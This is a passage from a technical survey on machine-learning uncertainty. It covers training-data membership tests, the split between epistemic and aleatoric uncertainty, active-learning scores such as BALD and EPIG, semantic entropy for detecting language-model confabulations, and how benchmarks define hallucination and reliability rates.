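Zhang and colleagues also accept tests based on watermarks. A language model generates the text, using a randomly chosen part of its vocabulary slightly more often than it otherwise would, and the owner later checks whether the suspect model's output shows the same pattern. The random choice serves the same purpose as the random string.

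The third method they accept is extraction, in which a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long passage word for word. They reason that a long, unpredictable passage has so many plausible alternatives that a model would almost never produce it by chance. This argument is convincing for several sentences of news prose, but weaker for short or predictable text. Morris and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of a text and asked for the rest. When the training set was large and free of duplicates, the models completed texts from it about as often as texts they had never seen. The Harry Potter objection applies to extraction too, since a model could have learned a famous passage from pages that quote it. Extraction also misses many training texts, including all 713 that the likelihood-ratio attack found.

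According to Zhang and colleagues, plaintiffs in copyright suits have typically relied on extraction. The New York Times, for example, showed ChatGPT continuing one of its articles word for word. Some authors pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, which is weaker evidence because it might have learned to do so from Wikipedia. The Times's suit and about a dozen others are now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Sag explains in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that both sides have asked him to rule without a trial on whether training on copyrighted books and news articles is fair use. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that OpenAI and Microsoft argue their models learn from the works rather than reproduce them, while the publishers call the training unlicensed copying that creates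 competing products. A membership test could at most help establish which works a company used, and the judge would still have to decide whether using them was fair.

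## Estimates of what a model does not know

Researchers estimate how much of a prediction's uncertainty comes from ignorance by comparing models that training might have produced, much as membership tests do. If several plausible models disagree about tomorrow's rain, more data could show which of them is right, but more data of the same kind may not help if they all give rain a 50% chance.

*Epistemic* uncertainty could be removed with more data or knowledge, while *aleatoric* uncertainty would remain however much one learned, given the available inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) links the growing importance of this distinction to the practical uses of machine learning and their safety requirements. For example, a doctor whose classifier gives an uncertain result for a scan would like to know whether more training could reduce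 the uncertainty or whether the patient needs a different test.

### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to separate the two starts with a set of models, each identified by its parameters θ and weighted by how plausible it is. For an input x with an unknown label y,

H[p(y|x)] = E_θ H[p(y|x,θ)] + I(y; θ|x)

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the models' weighted average prediction. The next term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term is the *mutual information* between the label and the parameters, which they interpret as epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average KL divergence from each model's prediction to the weighted average prediction, so it is zero when all the models agree.

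Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The table shows the split, in nats, under two sets of weights.

| Weights | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy within models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.892 | 0.342 | 0.325 | 0.017 |

The epistemic uncertainty has fallen from 0.37 nats to 0.02, although neither model's prediction has changed. The reference distribution is the weighted average of the two predictions, so it nearly matches the prediction of the model with 99% of the weight. The other model's prediction diverges from the average by 1.69 nats, but that divergence has a weight of only 1% in the score.

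A change in weights like this can be a sign of learning. If someone starts with equal weights and then sees the event happen twice, the odds in favour of the first model rise to 81 to 1, and the mutual information falls to about 0.02. But someone who favours the first model by 99 to 1 from the start gets almost the same score with no data, so you can't tell from the score whether it came from evidence or from the prior.

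Nobody can compute exact weights for a large neural network. Researchers often train five or ten copies from different random starting points and weight them equally, a method called a deep ensemble. A cheaper method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with random parts switched off. The choice of networks then takes over the role of the weights. If 99 networks in an ensemble of 100 give the event 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the score is again 0.02. (Semantic entropy, which groups a language model's sampled answers by meaning, doesn't make this split.)

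### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples people should label. Labels can be expensive, so the algorithm scores every input in an unlabelled pool and requests a label for the one with the highest score. A popular score is *BALD*, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which is the same mutual information:

BALD(x) = I(y; θ|x)

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, object that BALD rewards any information about the parameters, including information that doesn't affect the predictions a developer needs. Their alternative is the *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, an early form of which appeared in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021). It requires the developer to state a target distribution p*, which describes the inputs the model will have to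 deal with:

EPIG(x) = E_{x*∼p*} I(y; y*|x, x*)

Here x* is a random target input and y* is its label. EPIG is the average amount by which learning the label of x would reduce the entropy of the prediction for x*.

Suppose the two models above disagree about a picture of an 8 but make identical predictions for every 1 and 7. The 8 has a BALD score of 0.37 nats, because its label would help identify the better model, but its EPIG is zero if the task is to tell 1s from 7s.

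Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the gap between the information measurements give about a whole function and the information they give about the part a developer needs can grow without limit. In their example, a developer wants to know the height of an unknown smooth curve for inputs between 0 and 1. A hundred noisy measurements at inputs of 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000 would give about 35 nats of information about the whole curve, but practically none about its height between 0 and 1.

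Their first experiment used artificial points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes. Most points lay near the centre and a few lay far out. Starting with two labelled points from each class, an algorithm chose more from a pool of 100,000 until it reached a limit of 50 labels. BALD tended to choose points at the extremes, and this produced far less accurate classifiers than choosing points at random. EPIG favoured points where the target distribution was dense and performed well with the large pool. The researchers ran each method 100 times.

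Moving the target distribution changed which points had a high EPIG, even though the model and its labelled data stayed the same. It couldn't change the BALD scores, because their formula doesn't include a target distribution. Enlarging the pool with points from the same source made BALD perform worse, because there were more extreme points to choose from.

Bickford Smith and colleagues then used the MNIST digits to create three situations:

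| Setting | Digits in the pool | Digits in the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | All ten, equally common | All ten, equally common |
| Unbalanced | 5 to 9 ten times as common as 0 to 4 | All ten, equally common |
| Redundant | All ten, equally common | Only 1 and 7, equally common |

EPIG produced more accurate classifiers than BALD or random selection in every setting. Its lead over BALD was largest in the redundant setting, where four fifths of the pool was irrelevant to the task. On three other datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech), EPIG beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others.

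EPIG also worked well on the digits when the target inputs came from the pool instead of the real task, so a rough target distribution was apparently much better than none. This is encouraging because developers often don't know exactly which inputs their model will receive.

Information about parameters is still useful when the parameter itself matters, as when a scientist wants to measure a physical constant. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) also points out that EPIG ignores how much a label would help in learning a model's hyperparameters, which can include how smooth the model assumes a curve to be. If those settings are wrong, the model's estimates of what a label will reveal may be wrong too.

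*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) warns that mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. If the event in the two-model example really happens half the time, the averaged prediction of 0.5 is already the best possible, yet the split counts more than half of its entropy as removable. The paper suggests reading BALD as an approximate measure of how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters. This explains why BALD is often useful for choosing data even though it can be a poor estimate of what a model could eventually learn.

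### Disagreement and ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that a measure of ignorance should be highest for someone who knows nothing. If a coin's bias is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the total uncertainty about the next toss is 0.69 nats, but only 0.19 nats of it is epistemic when measured by mutual information. If someone instead knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and finds both equally plausible, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum, even though this person knows more about the coin.

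Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance. Both scores make sense as measures of how much a single toss would reveal, since it would settle whether the coin has two heads but show little about an unknown bias. It is a mistake to read the 0.19 nats for the unknown bias as a small amount of ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues also share Norton's doubt that a uniform distribution can represent complete ignorance.

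They object, too, that the score can change when beliefs shift without becoming more spread out. Models that give an event 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.02 nats, while models that give it 0.79 and 0.99 have 0.06. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) avoids this by splitting variance instead of entropy:

Var(y) = E_θ[p(1 − p)] + Var_θ(p)

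Here p is the probability each model gives to a label. The last term, the epistemic part, is 0.01 for both pairs, but it is still higher for the coin with two heads or two tails (0.25) than for the coin about which nothing is known (0.083). It also falls from 0.16 to 0.006 when the weights in the original example change from equal to 99:1, so a developer who uses variance still has to justify the weights.

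*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes choosing a measure of uncertainty by first specifying a decision and the loss from a mistake. Entropy is the right measure of total uncertainty under logarithmic loss, and variance is right under squared error. Without that step, people can use the same words for different quantities. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR Blogposts, argues that popular definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty directly contradict each other.

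Wimmer and colleagues also tested the entropy split on image classifiers. When they shrank pictures to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the epistemic estimate usually stayed very low. That may be reasonable, because so few pixels may not contain the answer, and more pictures of the same kind wouldn't supply it. Low epistemic estimates after training on very little data are harder to defend, because the estimate should be high when data is scarce.

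Another test compared an ensemble with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained network's parameters and draws models from it. The classifiers were trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then shown irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose under both methods but was about five times as high under the Laplace approximation, where almost all of the increase was epistemic. Under the ensemble, the increase was split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The estimate of how much uncertainty came from ignorance therefore depended on which of two reasonable methods was used to choose plausible models.

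### Evidential deep learning

Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so evidential deep learning is meant to estimate both uncertainties with one network. The network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of them. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) extended the idea from classes to continuous quantities and describes its method as needing no sampling of models. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) defines these networks by their ability to fall back on a uniform prior for unknown inputs.

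Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that most methods have settings that directly influence the amount of epistemic uncertainty, which makes the estimate "arbitrary to a large extent". In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen, Ryu and colleagues found an error in the earlier paper's proofs, which took the differential entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be 0 instead of minus infinity, but they reached a sharper version of the same conclusion.

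They show that several training objectives, which different researchers had justified in different ways, have the same ideal solution. For an input whose true class probabilities are η, the network should output the distribution

Dir(α₀ + η/λ)

Dir is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. The prior α₀ is usually 1 for each class, and λ is the weight the developer gives to a penalty for departing from the prior. The formula describes what a Bayesian would believe after seeing 1/λ labels for this input, in the proportions η. It does not include the size of the real training set.

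Suppose there are two classes with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the ideal network behaves as if it had seen ten labels for the input, and the mutual information is 0.038 nats. With λ = 0.01, it behaves as if it had seen a hundred labels, and the mutual information is 0.005 nats. These figures are the same whether the developer trained the network on a thousand examples or a million.

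Shen and colleagues observed this in real networks. As they added training data, accuracy rose but the epistemic estimate hardly changed. The aleatoric estimate varied with λ, even though λ is a training setting and cannot change how ambiguous the data are.

### Retraining as the reference

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) checked estimates of what a model does not know against an explicit reference distribution. To construct it, they repeatedly drew a new training set of the same size, trained an ordinary network on it and recorded the network's prediction for the same input. The spread of these predictions shows how much the answer depends on which training data were drawn. The likelihood-ratio attack on training data uses a similar distribution over training runs.

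The researchers used a synthetic problem so that they could draw as much new data as they needed. The true probability of a positive label followed a smooth curve between 0.5 and 0.9, and the training inputs covered only half of the range on which they tested the networks. To build the reference, they trained 100 ordinary networks for each training set size of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

One evidential method produced almost no epistemic uncertainty without a penalty. Adding the penalty widened its estimates, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there was no training data. Another method could give very different estimates when retrained on the same data. Changing λ over a wide range didn't bring either method close to the reference. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples.

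Retraining measures how much a prediction would vary if the same procedure had received different data. Jürgens and colleagues don't present this variation as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the choice of network, loss and training algorithm. It also misses any error that every run makes. If all 100 networks are wrong in the same way, their predictions will hardly differ.

Developers usually have only one dataset, so they can't retrain a model on new ones. Shen and colleagues approximated such retraining by training several models on random subsets of the data, then training a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty shrank as the amount of data grew, as it should. The method was also among the best at detecting misclassified images and images from outside the training distribution, but it requires training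 the extra models first.

### Collapse in large models

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a more flexible learner should have more epistemic uncertainty, because more hypotheses can fit its data. However, Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that ensemble estimates of this uncertainty tend to fall as the networks get larger.

Combining ensemble members into groups can reduce the mutual information between their predictions. Suppose four networks give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mutual information is 0.37 nats. Now average each 0.9 with a 0.1 and treat each pair as one model. Both pairs predict 0.5, so the mutual information between them is zero. The networks still disagree, but the disagreement is now within the pairs, where it is classed as aleatoric uncertainty. In general, as the groups grow, their average predictions converge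 and the mutual information between them approaches zero.

Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs into groups. As the groups became fewer and larger, the mutual information for pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, shrank towards zero and gradually became worse at detecting those pictures. In a smaller example with only four training points, the epistemic uncertainty became low even far from any data.

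He suspects that a wide network works like an ensemble because its layers average over many internal units. When he widened simple networks trained on handwritten digits, the mutual information of ten-network ensembles fell for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, while accuracy stayed about the same. He also split one wide network into ten overlapping parts. The parts made different predictions and recovered much of the mutual information of an ensemble of separately trained networks. These results fit his explanation, but he acknowledges that they don't prove it.

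Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, identify another cause, which is that a small ensemble limits how much of the uncertainty can be epistemic. Suppose there are two classes and an ensemble's average prediction gives one of them 95%. In an ensemble of 20, 19 networks could give that class 100% and one could give it 0%, in which case all the uncertainty is epistemic. Two networks can't disagree that much and still average 95%. Their epistemic share is highest when one gives the class 100% and the other gives it 90%, and even then most of the entropy comes from the second network's own uncertainty.

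| Networks in the ensemble | Highest possible epistemic share when the average prediction is 95% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 100% |

The limit tightens as predictions become more confident. When the predictions of ten networks average 99%, at most 42% of their uncertainty can be attributed to ignorance. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so they reach this limit more often. Christensen and colleagues prove the shape of the limit for two classes and support it with simulations for more than two.

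They also trained ensembles of image classifiers in four sizes, from 4 million to 41 million parameters. The epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20% for the largest size. Adding networks to an ensemble raised the share. They don't claim that the limit is the only cause of the collapse, and Kirsch's explanation could also be right.

### Rankings without a reliable scale

Many uses of these scores need only a ranking. A detector must give unfamiliar inputs higher scores than familiar ones, and an active learner must find the most useful example in the pool. Dividing every score by ten would not affect either task. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that this is probably why evidential methods do well at detection even though their numbers have no quantitative meaning. Shen and colleagues regard these methods as useful for detection but say they don't measure what their users think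 they measure.

The results on larger models partly support this defence. In Kirsch's experiment with handwritten digits, wider networks had lower mutual information but were slightly better at telling digits from clothing. In tests by Christensen and colleagues, the largest classifiers had the lowest epistemic share and were best at detecting pictures from classes they hadn't trained on. However, the aleatoric estimate was often better at detecting those pictures than the epistemic one, which is hard to explain if the two measure separate things.

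*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives better evidence for the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It studies models that predict human-readable concepts and then use them to reach an answer. Epistemic uncertainty, measured by an ensemble's variance, was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same for both. The two scores also selected different concepts for a person to correct.

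These successes may not carry over to more ambiguous data. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators were almost useless for ranking when the data had substantial aleatoric uncertainty. Most pictures in CIFAR-10 and MNIST have one clearly correct label, so tests on them largely avoid this problem.

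A ranking by uncertainty can also depend on the weight given to each model. Suppose models A and B disagree about one picture, while A and C disagree about another. If C has more weight than B, the second picture can rank as more uncertain, and swapping the weights of B and C then reverses the order.

### When low epistemic uncertainty is no licence to trust

A good ranking is not enough when a system compares its scores with a fixed threshold. Suppose a hospital sends every scan with a mutual information above 0.1 nats to a doctor. If it switches to a larger ensemble that ranks the scans just as well but gives scores a tenth as high, a scan that used to score 0.5 will score 0.05 and no longer reach the doctor. The same could happen to an imitator that asks for help when unsure. A rule that refers the most uncertain 5% of scans would still work after the change of scale, but it would still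 refer only 5% on a day when a faulty scanner spoiled half of them.

Low epistemic uncertainty doesn't mean that a prediction is likely to be right. If every model gives a tumour a 50% chance, the mutual information is zero, but the diagnosis is as likely to be wrong as right. Shen and colleagues therefore used total uncertainty to find misclassified images. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), on recognising facial expressions, notes that corrupting an image can raise the estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It therefore checks the aleatoric estimate against how much people disagree about the expression, and the epistemic estimate against a known change in the images.

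The most serious error is to treat agreement among models as evidence that they are right. Networks trained on one hospital's scans may all have learned to recognise a mark that its scanner leaves on the images of sicker patients. They would agree at another hospital too, and BALD and EPIG would both be close to zero, because both calculate a label's value from the models' own predictions. Checking the classifier's answers on 300 randomly chosen scans from the new hospital would be more informative, and would almost certainly reveal a shared error this common. If the classifier made no mistakes on those scans, its error rate there would probably be below 1%.

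## Uncertainty and guessing in language model answers

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model answers in free text. A model asked several times for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". Entropy is high here if each wording counts as a separate outcome, even though the model gave the same answer each time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring entropy over meanings:

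1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model, or a smaller program built for the purpose, makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability of each group g, either from the model's own probabilities for its answers or from the share of the ten answers that fall in the group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, which is the *semantic entropy*.

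High semantic entropy is meant to flag what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model may name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one attempt and a similar but wrong protein on the next. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings.

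### How finely to group the answers

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers when someone asks where the actress Judi Dench was born. Five give York, and five give only Yorkshire, the county around York. The entropy is 2.30 nats if each wording counts as a separate answer, 0.69 nats if York and Yorkshire count as two answers, and 0 if they count as one. The rule in step 2 counts them as two, because being born in York implies being born in Yorkshire but not the reverse.

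In a real case of this kind, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998, so the method split them into two groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues comment that the difference probably didn't matter in that context. It would matter to a lawyer checking whether a contract had expired by September 1998. The right grouping depends on which differences would change what the user does, and a general test of whether two sentences imply each other can't identify those differences.

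Even with a sensible grouping, a score of zero is weak evidence that an answer is true, because a model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't detect such errors. *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, makes this its main criticism of the field, arguing that most current methods only cluster a model's own answers and so measure consistency instead of correctness. Ten samples can also miss rare answers. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from all ten about 60% of the time.

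### Questions with several true answers

Semantic entropy has the opposite problem when a question has several correct answers, since a model that varies its answers may be right every time. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue for comparing the model's predicted distribution p with the true distribution of answers, p*, in such cases. As with the forecaster in the rainy town, the cross-entropy is an entropy plus a divergence, H(p*) + D(p*‖p). H(p*) comes from the question having several answers (the aleatoric part), and D(p*‖p) comes from the model's error in estimating p*. If only one answer is correct, H(p*) is zero and the divergence is the surprisal of that answer.

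One of their questions asks for a component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs (heat, fuel and oxygen). The table compares two possible predictions for a question with three candidate answers. All figures are in nats.

| Model's probabilities | Entropy | Divergence if only the first answer is correct | Divergence if all three are equally correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
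| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The prediction with the higher entropy is worse when the question has one correct answer and better when it has three. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed from the model's distribution alone can distinguish the two cases.

Mutual information among several models doesn't solve the problem either, because their average prediction can match the true distribution even when they disagree, as with the two models that gave an event 0.9 and 0.1.

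To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p*. They took two collections of questions with several answers and estimated how common each answer is by counting how often the corresponding fact appears in English Wikipedia. For the fire triangle, they counted 31 statements for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 35%, 36% and 29%. The resulting datasets are MAQA*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA*, with 2,553. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

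They then tested three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The scores below are the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by the model's divergence from p*, so random guessing would score 0.5. TriviaQA is a standard set of trivia questions with one answer each.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
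|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network reading the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Some methods did worse than guessing on the most ambiguous questions, because high entropy on these questions tended to mean that the model had matched the true spread of answers.

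These results are strong evidence against treating entropy as a general measure of ignorance. The choice of p* is less convincing, because a model that always answers "heat" is correct every time yet diverges greatly from the Wikipedia counts. For someone who wants one true answer, a better measure is the total probability the model gives to correct answers. By that measure, both predictions in the first table are perfect when all three answers are correct. The first prediction's high entropy would still wrongly suggest ignorance, but the second prediction, which has low entropy, would no longer count as an error.

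The true spread matters more when the user needs the proportions. A health service that asks which drugs doctors use for type 2 diabetes wants to know how common each one is. Even then, Wikipedia is a doubtful reference, since how often it mentions a drug doesn't measure how often doctors prescribe it. Tomov and colleagues chose text frequencies because models learn from text, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that a language model would approach these frequencies given unlimited data.

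### Calibration on one set of questions

To use any of these scores to decide when a model should answer, a developer has to convert the score into a probability that the answer is right. The conversion is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the answers assigned an 80% probability are right. Calibration is an average over an evaluation distribution, so it can fail when the questions change.

Suppose a model gives each of its answers an 80% chance of being correct, and it is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. The same model is overconfident by 15 percentage points on a test with only hard questions and underconfident by 15 points on a test with only easy ones. A test can also be too easy because its questions overlap with the model's training text.

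Tomov and colleagues tested such a change of questions, although they measured ranking rather than stated probabilities. A developer could calibrate semantic entropy on TriviaQA, where it ranks errors well, and then deploy the model on questions like those in MAQA*. Recalibrating on the new questions would correct the average confidence but couldn't restore the ranking, so the new probabilities would be nearly the same for every question and of little use for deciding which answers to check.

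Detectors that learn from labelled examples also depend on the questions they were trained on. Farquhar and colleagues trained one to predict from a model's internal state whether the model's answer was right, and it did worse when they tested it on a different set of questions. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples and did better in that test, but a developer still has to choose a cutoff, and one chosen on trivia questions may be wrong for medical ones.

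### The denominator of a guessing rate

Most users never see a probability. They see an answer or an admission that the model doesn't know, so some benchmarks measure how often models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The questions cover subjects such as law, health and software, and each has a short, exact answer. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The published "hallucination rate" is

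incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about 49% of all the questions.

Two invented models show how much the denominator matters.

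| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 30% |
| Wrong | 15% | 14% |
| Abstained | 15% | 56% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 14% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 18% | 32% |

Models A and B give false answers almost equally often, and an answer from B is nearly twice as likely to be false as an answer from A. The hallucination rate nevertheless makes B look far more reliable.

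Real models show a similar pattern. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% at launch, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 67% and a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 43, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 73%, nearly three times Haiku's, although the two models gave wrong answers about equally often.

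MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate at that time, 1%. A program that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and omits those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. In early November, the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Carbon also had the best net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 had the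 highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Carbon is the more cautious of the two whichever denominator one uses.

### The case for the conditional rate

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. It therefore isolates what the model does when it lacks the answer, which matters to a user whose questions are harder than those in the benchmark. Suppose a model guesses wrongly on 90% of the questions it can't answer correctly. If more training raises its accuracy from 40% to 70%, its wrong answers fall from 54% of all questions to 27%, but its hallucination rate stays at 90% because it is no more likely to abstain on the questions it can't answer correctly.

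The hallucination rate can also show a change in behaviour that accuracy does not. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest rise in accuracy. Most of the improvement must have come from the new model abstaining or giving partial answers where its predecessor would have been wrong.

Comparing the rates of different models is harder, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. Two models could behave identically when they don't know an answer, each giving a wrong answer for 80% of dates and 20% of part numbers and declining the rest. If the first model doesn't know 10 dates and 30 part numbers, it gives 14 wrong answers to 40 questions, a rate of 35%. If the second doesn't know 30 dates and 10 part numbers, its rate is 65%.

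Artificial Analysis could check for this by comparing two models only on the questions that neither answers correctly. Publishing all four counts for each model would also let readers choose the denominator. A user who checks every answer may care most about accuracy, while one who can't check any should look first at the share of the model's attempted answers that are wrong.

### Easy questions that models must answer every time

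AA-Omniscience scores abstaining above a wrong answer because its questions are hard enough to need an expert. On easy questions, it is reasonable to count both as failures, as *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does. In that benchmark, models have to count the mugs in a picture, for instance, or follow a simple rule for rearranging letters.

The researchers at Google chose the questions to be easy for people and hard for models. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five AI models failed it at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variations on it, such as a new picture with different objects, and kept only those that some model failed. Four people tried each initial question, and the researchers removed it if fewer than three succeeded. After further checks, they had 544 questions in 136 families of four.

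This selection affects the scores of both groups. A single person answered 80.3% of the candidate questions correctly, but 90.8% of the ones that survived. The models' scores can't be read as error rates in ordinary use, because the researchers had discarded easy questions that no model failed. (Most of the 18 models in the final test came out after the questions were finished, so the selection was aimed at their predecessors.)

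The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. The scores varied more when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be correct on all 16 attempts, four at each of the four questions in a family.

| Model | One attempt | All 4 attempts at a question | At least 1 of 16 in a family | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
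| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is thus 63%, 91% or 99% reliable, depending on how one combines the same answers. The last column is relevant to a company that runs a task thousands of times without supervision, while the first column is more useful to a person who asks one question and can easily spot a mistake.

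Requiring all 16 answers to be correct lowers any score that isn't already 100%, by an amount that depends on whether errors repeat. Someone who is right 90.8% of the time, like the people in the study, would get all 16 right in only 21% of families if every attempt were an independent draw. If that person always gave the same answer to the same question, only four draws would be independent, and the figure would be 68%. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people to repeat the questions, so their human baseline applies only to single attempts. For the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they failed every time and half from questions they answered inconsistently.

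Success on one question was also poor evidence about the others in its family. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong or missing answers. Testing only the other three questions would have made the task look nearly solved.

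The overall score also depends on the mix of subjects. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the families on mathematics and following rules, but only 69.9% of those on vision. Its overall score of 80.5% would be higher for a user who never sends pictures. People, by contrast, were most accurate on vision, so keeping questions that people find easy tends to favour vision questions, which are hardest for models.

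Refusals lowered some of the scores. Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, and if those had counted as correct, it would have passed 67.4% of families instead of 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless and basic. On AA-Omniscience, the same refusals would have lowered the model's hallucination rate if it would otherwise have answered incorrectly.

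## Surprise scores in exploring agents, automated research and driving

When an analogue television loses its signal, the screen fills with random dots called snow. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, points out that snow carries the most Shannon information of any television programme and is also the most boring. On a screen of 10,000 pixels, each black or white with equal probability, every picture of snow has a surprisal of 10,000 bits. Pictures in a film have far less, because neighbouring pixels and successive pictures resemble each other.

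Baldi's solution is to measure how much an observation changes the viewer's beliefs. Most researchers now compute this *Bayesian surprise* as

Bayesian surprise = D(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

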